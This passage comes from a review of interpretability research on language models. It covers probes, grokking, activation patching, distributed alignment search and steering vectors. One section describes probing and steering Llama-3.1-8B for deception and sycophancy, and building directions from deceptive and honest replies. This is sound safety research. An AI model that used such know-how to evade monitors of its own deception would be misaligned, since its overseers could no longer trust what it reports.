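where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the model had represented masses and distances in a usable form, this should have been easy to learn. The predicted forces were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for formulas to describe the predictions, and it found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one of them, the force depended only on cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses and positions.

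Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello. A transformer trained on games was no better than an untrained one at giving the same answer for move lists that lead to the same board (0.703 against 0.708). When they fine-tuned a network of another design to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong, but the wrong board often allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. They suggest that the models recover just enough of the board to find legal moves. This is compatible with the earlier probes and edits, because Othello-GPT can represent the board and use it to choose moves without relying on it when learning a new task from a small set of examples.

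The failure on orbits may be largely due to how the data was encoded. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa and colleagues had divided the range of each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the model had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly (R² of 0.86). Liu and colleagues instead trained transformers on plain coordinates and varied how many past positions the models could use. With two positions, a linear probe recovered the force almost perfectly (R² of 0.999). With 100, it recovered the force less well (about 0.9) but the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (0.998). The models with more positions also made better predictions, so an accurate model can contain Kepler's ellipses instead of Newton's law.

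The force reading is less impressive than it looks. Over short time steps, the force on a planet is roughly proportional to

next position − 2 × current position + previous position

This is a linear sum, so a linear probe could approximate the force from any state that contains the two known positions and a good prediction of the next one. Liu and colleagues also did not repeat the fine-tuning test that the original model had failed, and their simulations left out differences in mass.

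### Slow progress before a sudden jump

None of these experiments shows whether the internal structure or the behaviour came first. The clearest case where the structure came first is "grokking", in which a network fits its training examples early but starts to get new ones right only much later. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The model trained on 30 percent of all possible pairs and soon got all of these right, but its accuracy on the other pairs approached 100 percent only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

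By studying the weights of the finished network, Nanda and colleagues worked out how it adds. It places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds by rotating. The logit of a possible answer c is approximately a weighted sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each term is at its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. One value of k would not be enough. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high still scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so the sum singles out the right one.

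Nanda and colleagues then applied two measures to the earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the network's error when only these five frequencies remain in its logits. Excluded loss is its error on the training examples with those frequencies removed, which shows how far the network still relies on memorised answers.

| Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Error on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
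| 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the network was therefore shifting from memorised answers to the circular method, although its accuracy on new pairs did not reflect this. That accuracy jumped when weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, removed what was left of the memorised solution.

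This is good evidence that an ability can build up before it shows in the answers, but it doesn't show that the logits lacked the ability. Both measures are themselves computed from the logits, over all 12,769 pairs of numbers at once. They also depend on five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network, so nobody could have used the measures to predict the jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this field, notes that such measures usually come from the completed mechanism and are then applied to earlier points in training.

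Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found a similar delay in diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise. They trained small models on images of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles. At first, the models drew something like one of the circles they had been trained on. Park and colleagues could get a small blue circle by changing a model's internal representations well before an ordinary request for one worked. They suggest that generative models in general acquire abilities internally before ordinary requests can elicit them. Their evidence comes mainly from toy images with two or three properties, where it is easy to know which internal change to try.

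### Readable early, written late

Several studies have found that probes can read information from a language model's internal states before the model can give it in its output. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that, on all eight of its tasks, probes could extract the right output token at checkpoints where the model could not yet produce it. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) describes a test in which a 32-billion-parameter model was asked where a vector had been added to its internal states. After 8.4 billion training tokens, a probe found the location 98.3 percent of the time, while the model answered correctly 11.1 percent of the time, the rate expected from guessing. By the end of pretraining, 89.6 percent of the model's answers were correct. But a probe already found the location 37.2 percent of the time before any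 training, so some of its success came from the change being easy to detect in any network.

Part of the delay comes from the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final state into logits. It also starts out random and has to be learned. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied a one-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints. They took the state the model computes for "The keys to the cabinet" after 1,000 of its 143,000 training steps. The matrix from that point in training scored "is" higher than "are", but the matrix from the end of training gave "are" for the same state. A model can therefore be misaligned, in Villuri and colleagues' sense, simply because it is early in training.

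Using the final matrix brings in what the model learned later, so this swap can't establish what the early model could do. He et al. therefore also trained small models that differed only in how fast the unembedding matrix learned. When the matrix learned faster, the gap between probe and output closed sooner, and the model's final quality hardly changed. They trained each model only once, but the result suggests that when an ability appears in a model's answers depends partly on a training setting that has little to do with the ability.

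Information may also be readable inside a model before it influences the output. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) used fixed probes on models of six sizes at eight training checkpoints, and found that the probed directions became readable before changing them affected the output.

Later in training, behaviour can improve while the probed information stays the same. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The share of problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent. Over 13 checkpoints, a probe for detecting when a number in the reasoning was 3 too high had an AUC between 0.80 and 0.84, with no detectable trend. The same method could distinguish early from late checkpoints at the output token, so it could detect some changes. But a gain of 3.3 points is small, and an AUC for one kind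 of error could easily miss whatever produced it.

### Repairing mixed-up pairs at successive checkpoints

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* combines probes with interventions in Pythia. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave the models lists of paired words, such as "lock: balance", followed by distracting text and a question about one of the pairs. This tests binding, the ability to track which items go together. With six pairs, a random choice among the listed answers would be right 16.7 percent of the time.

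Probe accuracy rose during training in the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, but not in two smaller ones. In a second version of the experiment, written with separate analysis code, probe accuracy for the 1.4-billion-parameter model rose from 26 to 97 percent, while the accuracy of the model's own answers reached only 61 percent. At the last checkpoint, the probe identified the right answer on 95 percent of the questions the model got wrong. The probe's lead over the answers grew with training, but the test did not detect a reliable delay between when the probe began to improve and when the answers did, so the growing lead does not show that the information appeared first.

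Ravulapalli and Chadha then tried to correct the errors by adding to the internal states a direction that pointed from the model's answer towards a target. The target was either the correct answer, which the researchers supplied (the gold target), or the answer the probe had decoded. As a control, they added a random direction of the same size.

| Model | Training step | Errors | Repaired with gold target | Repaired with probe's target | Repaired with random direction |
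|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 29 | 18 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 214 | 98 | 35 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 182 | 159 | 100 | 15 |

The 239 repairs at step 8,000 show that the smaller model's later layers could turn the right direction into the right word. They don't show that the model's states already contained the answers, because the researchers supplied them. The 56 repairs with the probe's target are the better test of what the states contained, because the researchers didn't supply the correct answers when making these repairs.

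The two interventions are identical whenever the probe is right. So at step 8,000, the probe was right on at most 115 of the 298 errors: the 56 that its target repaired and the 59 that the gold target did not. In a separate set of trials with the same model, the probe was right on 74 of 321 errors at step 8,000 and on 225 of 272 at the end of training. Better targets therefore probably explain much of the rise from 56 to 174 repairs, although the saved data don't record which targets were right in the steering runs. If so, the 1.4-billion-parameter model could act on the right direction before its states reliably contained the information, which is nearly the opposite of having the information but not yet being able to use it. This order may not be general, because the larger model's response to the gold target was still growing after step 8,000.

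Counting only repaired errors also leaves out the correct answers that steering made wrong. Across all trials, steering with the probe's target lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 25.5 to 23.8 percent at step 8,000. At step 143,000, it raised accuracy from 32.3 to 75.3 percent, so by then the probe could supply something the written answers lacked.

The example with logits (0, Z − 2) showed that whether the logits also lacked the right answer is a separate question. Ravulapalli and Chadha detected no advantage for the last state in a test on 193 errors from the final checkpoint of the 1.4-billion model. The difference in log loss, a measure of prediction error, between the decoder of the logits and the decoder of the states was −0.007, with a 95 percent interval from −0.179 to 0.162. But the decoder of the states was right on only 14 percent of these errors and the decoder of the logits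 on 18 percent, close to chance for the six listed answers. Both decoders had only 20 training examples for each of the 25 candidate answers and were tested on new wording. Because both performed so poorly, comparing them reveals little about which source holds more information, and the null result leaves open whether the logits had lost the right answer.

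## Copying internal states from one run into another

The most direct way to test whether a model uses an internal state is patching, which means replacing that state with one the same model computed for a different text.

### Source, target and control

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains the procedure with famous landmarks. In the source run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter saves one internal state, such as the one at "Tower" after layer 12. In the target run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in", and the experimenter replaces the state at "Colosseum" after layer 12 with the saved one. The remaining layers then run as usual. If the model writes "Paris", the copied state probably contained the information the later layers need to name the city.

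Invented logits show how to score the result:

| Run | Paris | Rome | Margin, Rome minus Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source: Eiffel Tower | 9 | 4 | −5 |
| Target: Colosseum | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Target with the Eiffel Tower state | 7 | 5 | −2 |
| Target with a state from a text about soup | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1 |

A common measure is the share of the target's margin that the patch removes:

share removed = 1 − (margin after the patch) / (margin before the patch)

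The Eiffel Tower state removes 1 − (−2/5), or 140 percent. Anything above 100 percent reverses the model's preference. The soup state has nothing to do with Paris, but it still removes 80 percent because it wipes out what the model had computed about the Colosseum. The logit of Paris distinguishes the two cases, rising by 4 with the Eiffel Tower state and by only 0.5 with the soup state.

A patch is bound to succeed at some sites. Before the first layer, the state at "Tower" is little more than the word itself, so copying it amounts to editing the prompt. After the last layer, the state at the final token is used only to compute the next token's logits, so copying it copies the source run's answer. Patches between these two points are more informative. A patch that changes nothing is hard to interpret, because the same information may be stored elsewhere in the model.

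### Swapping one variable

Copying a whole state transfers all the information in it. Geiger and colleagues developed interchange interventions to test specific ideas about how a network computes. These compare the effect of a swap inside the network with the effect of the same swap inside a proposed algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the general theory.

Suppose a network sees four items and has to answer YES if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm first computes LEFT (whether the first two items are the same) and RIGHT (whether the last two are), and then checks whether LEFT and RIGHT agree:

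| Run | Items | LEFT | RIGHT | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A, A, B, C | same | different | NO |
| Source | D, E, F, F | different | same | NO |
| Target with LEFT from the source | A, A, B, C | different | different | YES |

Both ordinary runs end in NO, so copying the source's whole state would also give NO. The network should answer YES only if the swap changes LEFT and leaves RIGHT unchanged. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. A perfect score means every tested swap has the same effect in both, but *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that several algorithms can fit the same network.

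Single units rarely correspond to a variable like LEFT. Geiger and colleagues therefore introduced distributed alignment search in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). It looks for a subspace, meaning one or more directions in the space of internal states, that behaves like the variable. For a single direction v of length 1, a swap between a target state t and a source state s gives

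new state = t + (v · s − v · t) v

The swap changes only the part of the internal state that lies along the direction v. The search adjusts v by gradient descent, without changing the network's weights, until the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method so that it also learns how many directions a variable needs, and applied it to the language model Alpaca.

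In a small network trained on the equality task, Geiger and colleagues found subspaces that matched the algorithm perfectly. They also found a perfect match on a task about whether one word's meaning entails another's, but that subspace could be split into parts that encoded the identity of the words. A subspace can therefore behave like a variable in every swap and still consist of simpler parts.

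### Questions that need two steps

A model can have every fact it needs and still fail to combine them. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They collected cases in which a model could name John Lennon as the performer and Yoko Ono as Lennon's spouse, but failed on the combined prompt. They removed prompts that the model could answer with part of the first step missing, because it might be able to guess those answers.

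To see when Lennon first appears in the model, the researchers copied states from the word "Imagine" into an unrelated prompt, where they replaced a placeholder at the end of a list of names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East". If the model then wrote about John Lennon, they counted the state as encoding him. They found the bridging entity (Lennon in this example) in 41 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the model and whether it had answered correctly. It usually appeared in early layers, and the final answer appeared later, at the last token of the original prompt.

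Biran and colleagues suggest that the second step sometimes starts too late. Earlier layers may hold the fact about Lennon's spouse, but the computation has already passed them by the time the model identifies the performer as Lennon. To test this, they ran the prompt, saved a state from a later layer and copied it into an earlier layer at the same token position in a second run. This method, called back-patching, gives the model another pass through the layers in between.

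| Model | Layer where the bridging entity appears, correct answers | The same, failed answers | Failures corrected by back-patching the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 62% |

Back-patching corrected 32 to 66 percent of the failures across both positions tested. The evidence on timing is weaker, since the bridging entity appeared later in failed cases in only four of the six models, and in one of those the difference was just 0.2 layers.

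The correction rates also depend on knowing the answer. Biran and colleagues counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right name, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. They point out that this isn't a practical way to answer questions, because nobody knows in advance which pair will work. Still, a model is much less likely to produce the right name by chance than to pick the right one of two options. The results make it plausible that many of these failures happen because too few layers remain after the first step, not because the model lacks a fact.

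### States from a written chain

The source run can also be one in which the model writes out its reasoning. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B the 1,319 school mathematics problems of the GSM8K test set. They asked for step-by-step reasoning in one run and only the number in another. Llama got 84.6 percent right with written reasoning and 8.7 percent without. The researchers then copied the state of each reasoning token, at about half of the layers, to the last token of the number-only prompt and let the model answer.

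At least one patch led Llama to the right answer on 99.5 percent of the problems, including all but six of the 211 that its own chain had gotten wrong. But Llama's chains are about 170 tokens long, so a typical problem received more than 2,000 patches. On the problems with a wrong chain, an average of 13 percent of the patches succeeded.

As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 successful patches and replaced each copied state with a random vector of the same length. Only 20.7 percent still succeeded, so the content of the state usually matters. A state from another problem's chain would be a better control, because it would show whether the copied state helps by carrying information about the problem or just by getting the model to start reasoning.

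Several results suggest that patching works largely by getting the model to start reasoning through the problem. The patched model was right 62.5 percent of the time when it wrote out full steps, compared with 10.8 percent when it wrote only a short answer. Patches from the first quarter of the chain succeeded more often than patches from the last quarter (33.6 against 22.0 percent), although a worked-out answer should be easier to find near the end. When the model had enough room to write, patching a single early position and layer let it solve 71 to 80 percent of the problems.

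In Qwen, the success rate was highest at the last layer (35.3 percent). A patch there can change only the first token of the reply, since the rest of the run doesn't use that state. Changing one word can be enough to make a model write out its reasoning, even if the copied state doesn't contain a solution.

### One direction for each question

Mehrafarin and Konstas extended the method to 25 tasks and 9,120 questions in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. On average, 17 percent of Llama's chain states and 28 percent of Qwen's produced the correct answer when copied into the direct run. They call these states "recovering" and the rest "failed".

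A linear probe distinguished the two kinds of state on new questions from the same task, with an average AUC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. A probe trained on one task usually did better than chance on another, but the average AUC fell to 0.66 for Llama and 0.63 for Qwen.

They then used the labels to change the model's answers. For each question, they averaged its recovering states to get r and its failed states to get f, and combined the two:

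d = r − 0.5 f

Before the model wrote anything, they rotated the last state of the direct prompt, z, until it pointed along d, keeping its length:

new z = (length of z) × d / (length of d)

They did this once per question, at layer 29 of 32 in Llama and layer 25 of 28 in Qwen. Each question had its own direction, whereas most steering uses one shared vector.

| Run | Llama 3.1 8B, correct (%) | Qwen 2.5 7B, correct (%) |
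|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46 | 52 |
| Written chain | 69 | 77 |
| Rotated to the recovering mean, r | 80 | 82 |
| Rotated to d | 85 | 86 |
| Rotated to the failed mean, f | 9 | 16 |
| Rotated to the task's average d | 46 | 50 |

With the rotation to d, both models wrote an average of 19 tokens, about a tenth the length of their chains. Llama correctly answered 64 percent, and Qwen 70 percent, of the questions it had got wrong both when answering directly and when writing a chain. Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that for most questions the space of internal states contains a direction that leads to the correct answer, and that writing a full chain is not the shortest way to reach it.

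### What the answer key contributes

The directions depend on the answer key, because researchers can't identify the recovering states without it. When the answer to a question is True, some states in its chain make the direct run write True, and others make it write False. The average of the states that lead to True can be expected to lead to True as well. If the key had wrongly listed the answer as False, the researchers would have labelled the other states as recovering and might well have built a direction that leads to False.

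A long chain will nearly always contain some recovering states, even if the model's states carry no information about the answer. If each state led independently to one of four options at random, the probability that at least one of 20 states led to the right option would be 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7 percent. Real chains averaged about 200 states, although neighbouring states are far from independent.

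If luck of this kind matters, the rotation should have its biggest advantage over the chain when the model chooses from a short list. Averaging the rounded results for each task by the form of the answer gives this:

| Form of answer | Llama: direct / chain / rotated (%) | Qwen: direct / chain / rotated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Number (3 tasks) | 17 / 77 / 86 | 24 / 86 / 81 |
| Two options (6 tasks) | 60 / 78 / 90 | 66 / 80 / 91 |
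| Multiple choice (16 tasks) | 46 / 64 / 83 | 52 / 74 / 86 |

For Qwen, the rotation beats the chain of thought only on multiple-choice tasks. For Llama, it also wins by 9 points on tasks with numerical answers, which is harder to attribute to luck. But on the two tasks that need the most calculation, the rotated model still wrote out its steps, in 39 and 55 tokens. The researchers may have selected ways of starting a calculation that happened to lead to the correct answer.

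On Causal Judgement, a set of yes-or-no questions about causes, the probe's AUC for Qwen was 0.52, so recovering and failed states hardly differed in any consistent way across questions. The rotation still raised accuracy from 56 to 86 percent. These results are hard to explain unless the states differ mainly in which answer they lead to. A state that leads to Yes would then be recovering when the correct answer is Yes and failed when it is No. Probes did better on some other two-option tasks (0.78 on one about following directions), so this difference can't be the whole explanation.

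The published controls leave the issue open. The failed mean comes from the same chain and layer as the recovering mean, so its failure shows that not just any average of chain states will work. But the researchers chose its states because they led to wrong answers, so its low accuracy is expected. The average direction for each task gave no overall gain, which Mehrafarin and Konstas take as evidence that each question has its own task-solving direction. The lack of gain could also mean that the directions only encode answers, since averaging over questions with different answers would cancel such directions out.

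On the two calculation tasks, the task average raised Llama's accuracy from 9 to 32 percent and from 0 to 48 percent, which may have been because it made the model write steps. Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained a model to predict each question's direction from the direct prompt alone, without the answer key, but this gave no gain.

A more decisive control would be to build directions from a deliberately wrong answer key. If those directions produced the wrong answers just as reliably, the 85 percent figure would mostly measure how easily researchers can make the model give an answer they have chosen. So far, the results show that the last few layers of these models can turn a suitable state into the right answer, but not that the direct run had computed that answer.

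### Dormant pathways

A patch can also work through a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues show this with a tiny network that receives a number x and returns it. Its three hidden units take the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit therefore carries x to the output. The first unit also holds x but has no connection to the output, while the second is connected but always 0.

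If x is 1 in the target run and 5 in the source run, copying the third unit changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. If we instead patch along the direction that points equally towards the first and second units, the swap formula gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1, also 5. This second patch uses the first unit's copy of x, which isn't connected to the output, to activate the second unit, which is inactive in normal runs. Distributed alignment search scores directions by their effect on the output, so it can't distinguish between these two.

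They found a similar case in the small language model GPT-2. The task was to complete sentences like "After Ann and Tom met, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. They searched for a direction that encodes the order of the names:

| What they copied | Share of the margin removed |
|---|---|
| One direction in a feed-forward layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that can't affect the layer's output | 13.5% |
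| The whole feed-forward layer | −8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that can't affect later layers | 127.5% |

When Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of each direction, the one in the feed-forward layer lost most of its effect, but the one in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect. They therefore regard the residual-stream direction as a real example of how the model encodes name order.

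Wu, Geiger and colleagues, the inventors of distributed alignment search, reject the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard such effects as ordinary in distributed representations, which often vary in directions that don't affect the output. They also argue that removing the disconnected part would discredit even the third unit of the tiny network, because the same swap then gives 1.8 instead of 5.

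That calculation leaves the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch along a direction of length 1, and rescaling the remaining part to that length makes the output 5 again. But the same is true of the suspicious direction, so their check can't detect the problem in their own example.

Wu and colleagues have a better objection to the GPT-2 result. Patching the feed-forward direction changed the model's choice of name in at most 4.2 percent of cases, while searches on Alpaca reached an interchange accuracy of about 85 percent. They take the low rate as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often contribute to one choice, so a component that shifts half the margin matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

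The result for the whole layer favours Makelov and colleagues' interpretation. If the layer normally passed on the order of the names, copying the whole layer should have reduced the margin, unless another part of the layer exactly cancelled the effect. They consider such cancellation possible but unlikely. The same concern applies to the rotated states, since the last token of a direct prompt would not normally hold an average of states from a written chain.

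### Maps that fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a more general objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Distributed alignment search usually looks for a variable with a linear map, but the theory behind it doesn't require one. They prove that if the search may use any invertible map, then under fairly mild conditions every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it.

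One condition is that different inputs lead to different internal states, which Nikolaou and colleagues proved for standard transformers. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the inputs from the states, compute the algorithm's answer after a swap, and produce a state that makes the network give that answer, so the map performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

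In their experiments, this happened even with networks that could not do the task. They used the same kind of name-completion sentences with Pythia models and an algorithm that tracks the order of the names. Nonlinear maps reached an interchange accuracy of 100 percent on untrained models. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complicated map scored almost perfectly at every checkpoint. A linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

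The proof guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it will work on new data. When Sutter and colleagues tested a learned map on names absent from its training data, it failed. Strict held-out tests can therefore catch some of these false matches. The general proof also no longer applies if only linear maps are allowed, but a linear search can miss variables that the network encodes nonlinearly.

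Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complex a map should be allowed to be, and even their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy. As with probes, running the search on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the score the map can achieve by itself.

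## Adding directions to internal states

Steering adds a direction to a model's internal state, usually the same direction for every question, whereas patching replaces the state with one from another run. Researchers often try steering after a probe has succeeded, to see whether moving the states along a direction the probe can read changes what the model writes.

To build the direction, they collect two sets of texts, one with a property and one without it, such as deceptive and honest replies. They run the model on both sets, save the states at one layer and subtract one average from the other:

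v = average state with the property − average state without it

In a new run, they add this vector to the state at the chosen layer:

new state = state + α v

α sets the steering strength, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. Most studies add v at every token the model writes, and some also add it at the prompt tokens. The weights of a probe trained to tell the two sets apart can replace the mean difference as v.

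A probe's weights and the difference between mean states can give different directions, even when both come from the same states. Suppose a state has only two numbers. The second is the formality of the text, f. The first is f + 1 if the text is deceptive and f − 1 if it is honest. When formality varies a lot, the first number alone predicts deception poorly. A probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts the second number from the first, which gives 1 for deceptive text and −1 for honest text. If the deceptive and honest texts are equally formal on average, the difference between their mean states is (2, 0).

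An honest text with a formality of 0 has the state (−1, 0). Adding the mean difference gives (1, 0), the state of a deceptive text that is just as formal. Adding the probe's weights gives (0, −1), which gets the same probe score but is the state of a less formal deceptive text. Adding the weights also moves the first number only half as far, which matters if later layers use only that number. A good probe's weights cancel out whatever else varies in the states, and adding them changes those other things too. The mean difference has a different weakness, which is that it includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of texts, such as length or wording.

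### Inference-Time Intervention

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) popularised steering as a way to close the gap between the accuracy of probes and the accuracy of a model's answers. It reported that a probe on LLaMA-7B judged TruthfulQA answers correctly roughly 40 percentage points more often than the model's own answers were true. The two figures aren't really comparable. A probe would be right 50 percent of the time by guessing, but freely written answers have no such minimum, and TruthfulQA includes many questions chosen because an earlier model had got them wrong.

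An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Li, Patel and colleagues trained a probe on the output of each of the model's 1,024 heads, chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted their outputs at every token. Shifting along the mean difference worked much better than shifting along the probes' weights. The method raised a combined score for truth and informativeness from 32.5 to 65.1 percent in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions.

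Stronger steering made the answers less helpful. "I have no comment" counts as a true answer on TruthfulQA, so a model can score higher on truthfulness by avoiding the question. The researchers had to choose a strength that balanced truthfulness and helpfulness. The directions also came from TruthfulQA answers, whose style helps show which ones are right, so some of the gain may have come from a more cautious style.

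### Reading a property and changing it

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared the two kinds of direction in Llama-3.1-8B. They studied deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and whether a conversation has high stakes. They scaled the directions so that a strength of 1 covers the gap between the two average states.

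To test the high-stakes direction, the researchers added it to the model's internal states while the model read a low-stakes conversation, then asked the model whether the stakes were high. The last column below shows how much this changed the difference between the probabilities of YES and NO (YES minus NO), scaled so that 1 is the normal difference between low-stakes and high-stakes conversations. The conversations were real, unlike the artificial examples used to build the directions.

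| Direction | AUC as a detector | Change at strength 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.737 | 1.34 |
| Probe that learns which tokens matter | 0.755 | 0.68 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.774 | 0.32 |

The direction with the highest detection AUC was the least effective at changing the verdict. However, the AUCs were close together, and Bajwa and Poesio chose the steering layers by testing the mean difference, which gave that direction an advantage in steering.

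Bajwa and Poesio found the same pattern for deception but not for sycophancy. For sycophancy, the mean difference at the last token was the best detector (0.879), and the probe that learns which tokens matter steered best. The sycophantic and honest replies in that dataset share a template and differ mainly in the last word, so averaging over the whole reply dilutes the difference. They never steered with the last-token direction, so the exception may be due to the data.

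In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, a much larger study of steering in three small models, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also found that neither method was best in every model. The mean difference succeeded more often in Qwen3-1.7B (18.7 percent of attempts, against 10.7 percent for probe weights), while probe weights did slightly better in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. They tried different ranges of strength for the two methods, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better.

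The best layer for reading a property can also differ from the best layer for steering. Bajwa and Poesio could read high stakes best at layer 20, but steering worked best at layers 6 to 10. A property may be easiest to read after the model has finished using it, when changing it has little effect.

Changing the model's verdict on a text often had little effect on its own writing. On the real conversations, another language model rated how strongly the steered model's replies treated the situation as high-stakes, on a scale from 1 to 10. Adding the mean difference at strength 2 raised this rating only from 1.67 to 2.38. For sycophancy, at strength 1, the model became less likely to call a reply sycophantic, but the sycophancy rating of its own replies rose from about 1 to 9.42. Those replies were also much less coherent.

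### Starting written reasoning from inside

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to represent each internal state as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. Each feature has its own direction, so researchers can steer the model with one feature instead of the whole difference between two average internal states.

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, looked for features that start step-by-step reasoning. They gave models 1,000 training problems from GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, once with a request to reason in steps and once with a request for the answer alone. They picked the features that differed most at the start of the reply and tested them one at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B they chose a single feature and strengthened it only at the first step of writing:

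| Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Correct (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 24.5 | 17 |
| Answer alone, with the mean difference added | 68.4 | 88 |
| Answer alone, with one feature added | 73.3 | 83 |
| Request to reason in steps | 79.3 | 234 |
| Request to reason in steps, with the feature added | 84.1 | 227 |

The feature did only slightly better than the mean difference here, but the gap was much larger in Gemma-3-4B, where the researchers steered ten features at once (74.0 percent, against 16.2 percent for the mean difference).

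The gain may come largely from the first word. In one example, the most probable first tokens without steering were numbers and a dollar sign. With steering, the most probable was "Let", which often begins an explanation. Strengthening the feature even slightly later in the reply had much less effect. Starting the reply with "Let" without steering would show how much the feature contributes beyond the first word.

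In either case, an ordinary request brings out the ability more reliably than steering does, so the ability was not hidden. The steered model still writes out its steps, so the result doesn't show that it could have solved the problems in a single pass. The feature was no more active before right answers than before wrong ones, so it seems to mark a way of responding rather than knowledge of the answer.

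Steering Llama-3.1-8B did not help on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A limit on reply length is a more likely explanation than the one He and colleagues suggest, that such questions depend less on step-by-step reasoning. When asked to reason, Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 510 tokens on GPQA with a standard deviation of only 12, which suggests that nearly every reply was cut off near 512. It got 18.8 percent right, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than 3,500 tokens on these questions, and steering raised its accuracy from 34.3 to 41.4 percent.

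He and colleagues also suppressed 25 of these features in Qwen3-4B while it reasoned in writing. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1 to 12.1 percent, while its replies grew from 421 to 479 tokens. This is some evidence that the features contribute to reasoning. But suppressing 25 features at every token could disrupt a model in many ways, so suppressing 25 unrelated ones would be a useful control. If the same length limit applied, more of the longer replies may also have been cut off before the answer.

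### Features that follow the wording

A feature can start a chain of reasoning without representing reasoning. If it only makes the word "wait" more likely, strengthening it may lead the model to check its work, because checking usually follows "wait" in text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* and test how often such features respond to wording.

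In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, researchers selected the 100 features that best separated written reasoning from ordinary web text. For each feature, they then inserted a few of the words that activated it most into ordinary text. Between 45 and 90 percent of the features became noticeably more active.

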